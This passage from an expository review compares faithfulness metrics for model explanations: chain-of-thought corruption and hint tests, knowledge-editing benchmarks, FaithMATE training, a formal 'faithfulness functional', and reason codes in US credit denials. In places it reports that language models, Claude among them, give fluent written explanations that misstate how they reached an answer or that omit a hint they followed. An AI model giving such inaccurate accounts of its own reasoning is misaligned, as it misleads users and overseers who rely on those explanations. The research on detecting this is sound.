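Here $u \succ v$ means that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that score $F$ ranks $u$ higher. They acknowledge that estimating this probability is paradoxical, because it requires pairs of explanations whose correct order is known, and nobody can guarantee that order while people still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. They therefore paired explanations from established methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with random numbers, and assumed that the random numbers were nearly always less faithful.

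On three text datasets, with the language model BERT as the classifier, the real method's explanation got the better comprehensiveness score in 77% of pairs and the better sufficiency score in 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The score that did worst, at 8%, records only whether deleting the most important word changes the predicted class. Deleting one word rarely changes the class, so both explanations in a pair usually got the same result, and ties count as failures. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also take little compute, since they need only five runs of the model per explanation.

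The recommendation may not hold elsewhere. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency, on a partly different set of tasks. New versions that account for the size of the attributions reached 0.53 and 0.46. The scores also ranked the attribution methods differently.

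A score could rank real explanations above random numbers every time and still fail to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one, which is usually what researchers need it to do. Using these pairs also means assuming that the real explanation is more faithful than the random one. That may not hold, since many popular heatmap methods did no better than random removal in ROAR, Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

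### Scores for a language model's written explanations

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose that is false, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. Written explanations have no ranking of features to delete, so researchers use other scores:

- Hint tests put a hint in the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it.
- Word insertion adds a word to the question. If the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails.
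- Corruption tests apply to reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or replace it with dots, and the answer should change if the reasoning mattered. If they only paraphrase it, the answer should stay the same.
- CC-SHAP computes Shapley values for the words of the question twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and measures how similar they are.
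- Unlearning tests change the model's parameters so that it loses the knowledge in one step of its reasoning, then check whether its answer changes.

These scores often disagree. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two yes-or-no faithfulness scores to explanations from four language models. On about 310 questions from the ECQA dataset, the scores disagreed in 48% of cases on average, and in 54% for the model with the most disagreement. Of an average of 150 disagreements per model, 104 went one way and 46 the other, so neither score is just a stricter version of the other.

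*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that most claims that models' reasoning is unfaithful rely on hint tests, and that these tests can mislead. A model that follows a hint without mentioning it has left something out of its explanation, but the steps it did write may still have influenced the answer. Such an explanation would fail a hint test but might pass a corruption test.

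### Editing a model so that the true reason is known

Chan and colleagues' method doesn't work for prose explanations, because random text is obviously a bad explanation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this by editing what a model knows. Suppose they edit one copy to believe that Berlin is the capital of France, and another to believe that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both copies should answer no. For the Berlin copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is a faithful explanation, and the same sentence with London in place of Berlin is unfaithful. Both sentences are equally fluent and equally false, so a score can't identify the faithful one by favouring whichever sounds more plausible.

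They built four tasks in this way: checking facts, completing analogies, counting the objects of some type in a list, and answering questions that need several facts. In most experiments, they made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt. They wrote the explanations to match the edits, because the models' own explanations often failed to mention them. These are the shares of pairs that five of the scores ordered correctly, for the models Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B:

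| Score | Facts: Qwen, Gemma | Analogies: Qwen, Gemma | Counting: Qwen, Gemma | Several facts: Qwen, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting reasoning short | 0.75, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.47, 0.29 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Replacing it with dots | 0.82, 0.28 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.52, 0.47 |
| Inserting a mistake | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.60 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.44, 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing it | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.56, 0.51 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.51, 0.54 |
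| CC-SHAP on reasoning | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.54 |

Guessing would give 0.5. Only paraphrasing was above that in all eight columns of results, and the difference was statistically significant in just five. No score was significantly better than guessing on questions that need several facts. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not consistently improve the results.

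Word insertion and the test of whether explanations help another model predict the answer both scored close to zero, mostly because they are yes-or-no scores. Like Chan and colleagues' worst score, they usually give both explanations the same result. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded the corruption tests on Qwen as yes or no instead of measuring the change in the answer's probability, the figure for replacing reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01 on the facts task. Graded scores are therefore better for comparing explanations.

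The experiment depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on the facts task, but for fewer than half of the pairs on analogies, probably because the edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals. The answer key for analogies is therefore unreliable, so CC-SHAP's scores of 0.94 and 0.32 on that task can't be counted as a success or a failure.

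The high results for Qwen on the facts task are also fragile. When the edits were made to the model's parameters instead of the prompt, the score for replacing reasoning with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.46, and the score for cutting it short fell from 0.75 to 0.48. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two kinds of edit across all eight results, but this is almost entirely due to two scores that were near zero both times. Without them, the correlation is about −0.4. The experiment is good evidence that no current score is dependable, but weak evidence about which one is best.

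### Training a model to improve one score

If two scores measure the same quality, a model that improves on one should improve on the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

1. Have a model write several chains of reasoning for each question, and grade them with one score.
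2. Train the model on the best chain, either by imitation or by teaching it to prefer the best chain to the worst.
3. Measure the trained model on all the other scores.

The experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on one of the four corruption tests improved another of them in 96 of 144 cases. That is more than the half expected from unrelated scores, but far from consistent, and the average gains were only about 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on the unlearning test more dependably improved the scores computed without changing the parameters, doing so in 47 of 55 cases.

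The mistake-insertion and paraphrasing tests conflicted, with paraphrasing scores getting worse in 8 of 12 cases after training on mistake insertion. Sun and colleagues think this is because a model scores well on paraphrasing when its answer stays the same, but on the other corruption tests when its answer changes. A model that ignored its written reasoning would get a perfect paraphrasing score and fail the other three tests.

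They also combined models trained on different scores. For Llama 3.1 8B, merging the model trained on shortened reasoning with the one trained on dots raised the shortened-reasoning score from 0.12 to 0.38. The paraphrase score, which should be close to zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. A developer who reported only the improved score would miss the change in the paraphrase score.

Sun and colleagues don't claim that the scores are valid, and gains across several scores don't establish that they are. In one of their examples, an untrained model chooses the right answer but gives reasons against it, while the trained model gives reasons that fit its answer. This consistency raises several scores, but it remains unknown whether the trained model's reasons also describe its computation better.

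### One model with three best explanations

In all these experiments, noise or a faulty answer key could explain some of the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues removed both possibilities with an example small enough to calculate exactly. They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders.

Their example has four features, all switched on, and a model that outputs 20. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. With only two features on, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Three attributions compete to explain the output. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each one's top two features serve as its rationale, and for infidelity the researcher switches off one feature at a time:

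| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The attribution (2, 4, 3, 1) ranks features 2 and 3 highest. With only those two on, the output is 7, so sufficiency is 20 − 7 = 13. With only features 1 and 4 on, the output is 5, so comprehensiveness is 20 − 5 = 15. Infidelity is the mean squared difference between the four attribution values and the true drops, which is (10² + 1² + 1² + 0²)/4 = 25.5.

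Each score ranks a different attribution first. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) gives the exact effect of switching off any one feature, yet it ranks last on the other two scores. The model isn't especially strange, since switching on a feature never lowers its output. More data or more careful measurement would not make the scores agree.

### A common form for faithfulness scores

To show where such scores differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all as one formula, which they call the faithfulness functional:

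$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{x' \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(x')\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation. The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs $x'$ to compare with the original input $x$. The rule $\ell$ turns the model's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ into a grade for the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the grades, usually by averaging them. Infidelity and sufficiency then look like this, with the signs reversed so that higher is better:

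| Part | Infidelity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | $x' = x - I$, for a random change $I$ | $x' = x_R$, with only the rationale kept |
| Grade | $-\bigl(f(x) - f(x') - \phi^{\top}(x - x')\bigr)^2$ | $f(x') - f(x)$ |
| Combination | Average over the changes | None needed, as there is one comparison |

For the attribution (2, 4, 3, 1), infidelity uses four comparisons with grades of −100, −1, −1 and 0, which average −25.5. Sufficiency uses one comparison, with a grade of 7 − 20 = −13.

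Shanklin and colleagues impose some conditions to keep the three parts separate. For example, the researcher can't look at the model's outputs when choosing the comparisons, and the grade can use the outputs only at $x$ and $x'$. The rewritten score must also rank all explanations exactly as the original does. They rewrote eight scores and sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Claim that the scores test | Scores |
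|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or follow changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the named features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The named features keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

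Some scores differ only slightly. Comprehensiveness and AOPC use the same method to grade explanations and combine results. They differ only in their comparisons, since comprehensiveness removes a whole rationale at once and AOPC removes features step by step. Scores in different groups use different standards to grade explanations, so a conflict between them is unsurprising.

### What an explanation claims

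Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that people have not fully specified. An explanation must be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of features is not a definite claim that can be checked for accuracy. "Income and savings mattered" could mean that the decision would change without them, or that they were enough to produce it, and choosing a score means choosing which of these claims to test. For the OR model, which needs only one of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the rationale $\{x_1\}$ is right if it means that $x_1$ is enough and wrong if it means that $x_1$ is necessary.

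They consider two rival accounts of why the scores disagree. One is that people disagree about what faithfulness means, as with fairness and privacy. They reply that all the scores they rewrite share one standard, because each judges an explanation by the model's outputs at chosen inputs.

The other rival explanation is that the scores all measure one quantity imperfectly. The reply is that the formula reproduces each score exactly, so the scores define different quantities rather than measuring the same one with different accuracy.

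The reply about a shared standard is partly circular, because the formula admits only scores that depend on the model's outputs, and all such scores share that standard. The formula leaves out tests that change the model itself, such as ROAR and the unlearning test. It also can't distinguish the short program from the branching program, because their outputs are always the same. Someone who thinks an explanation must describe the internal computation rejects the standard these scores share. The idea of a contested concept better fits that dispute over what faithfulness is. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales, and accept that several kinds of disagreement can occur together.

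The reply about thermometers could be used to defend any formula, since even a badly designed one defines some quantity exactly. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the ranking of methods changed. Users want to know which pixels mattered, and few care specifically how a classifier responds to random colours. Both replacements are attempts to find out which pixels mattered, so the change in ranking looks more like measurement error than a difference in meaning. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which of these the choice of replacement produces.

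If every score can count as a different specification, any bad score might be defended as one. The formula alone does not prevent this. Suppose someone reverses the sign of comprehensiveness, so that an explanation scores well when removing its features leaves the output high. The reversed score meets all the formal conditions. It would be reasonable for a list of features that supposedly did not matter, but it is absurd for a list of reasons.

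A formula alone cannot justify a faithfulness score. Anyone defending a score should be able to state in words the claim it tests and say why users would understand the explanation in that way. The score must also measure that claim well. A score that ranks an edge detector above other methods fails if the claim is about the classifier, and a score that nearly always produces ties is useless for comparing explanations, whatever the claim. Researchers therefore still need the reliability tests after they choose a specification.

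### Stating the claims before testing them

Written explanations make it easier to state the claim first. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FAX, in which a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits it into separate claims. FAX then tests doubtful claims by changing the input and running that model again. In one example, a program playing a survival game makes a stone pickaxe, and the drafted explanation is that it did so to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. FAX deletes or rewrites claims that fail and marks untested ones as uncertain.

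Kim and colleagues graded the final explanations by having another language model derive five predictions from each one about what the program would do in altered situations, then running the program to check them. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were correct, compared with 20% for the best alternative. When the model that wrote the draft was only asked to reflect on it, 18% were correct, so the improvement came from testing the claims.

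The grading somewhat favours FAX because it uses the same kind of altered inputs as the testing. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may have an easier test. Still, the result is easier to interpret than a comprehensiveness score, because a reader can see which claims were right.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In US lending law, an explanation has a definite purpose. A lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so a plausible but false reason is not acceptable. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The rules don't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that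 more than four are unlikely to help.

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and computes each factor's Shapley value for the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile. It then reports the factors with the largest values.

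The procedure doesn't mention a faithfulness score, but it relies on one implicitly. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, it ranks them in the same order as

$$\text{Corr}_{D}\left(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N \cap D|}{k}\right)$$

$N$ is the set of $k$ factors that the notice names. $D$ is a random group of factors, drawn with weights based on the Shapley formula, whose values the researcher replaces with those of the reference profile. The output $f$ is the log-odds of default, which rises with the predicted probability. A notice scores well if $f$ falls most when $D$ contains many of the notice's factors. This puts the procedure in the correspondence group, and the bank would have to justify two of the choices behind it.

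The rules support using an approved applicant as the reference profile, because the notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. One example method in the official interpretation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Comparing with approved applicants also fits the purpose of the notice, which is to show applicants where they fell short.

The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Suppose an applicant has five years of credit history, people who barely pass have four years, and the strong profile has fifteen. Comparing the applicant with the strong profile could make credit history a principal reason for refusal, even though the applicant already meets the standard on that factor.

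The rules don't specify how to treat factors that interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, giving each 2, and leave the other two at 3 and 2.5. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries.

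But correcting either of the interacting factors alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. The notices are also supposed to help people correct mistakes in their records, yet if the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by their separate effects is no general solution. If the penalty applied when either factor was bad, as in the OR model, correcting one would change nothing and neither would get any credit. Separate effects can mislead even in the original example, as a comparison of three ways to choose two reasons shows:

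| Rule for choosing | Reasons in the notice | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Shapley values | Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 |
| Largest separate effects | Short history and high credit use | 4 |
| Largest joint effect (comprehensiveness) | Late payments, plus either short history or high credit use | 7 |

Comprehensiveness identifies the pair of factors that would help most, but it can't be used to rank a short history against high credit use, and the error may be in only one of them. Shapley values divide the responsibility without counting the shared 4 points twice, which suits a notice that reports how much each factor contributed. However, the rules don't require notices to report this, and Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice open.

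In this example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, which is within the number the CFPB considers helpful. A lender whose model uses dozens of factors would have to decide whether the notice should mainly show how much each factor contributed to the decision, help the applicant qualify or help them find errors, and then choose a score that tests for that.
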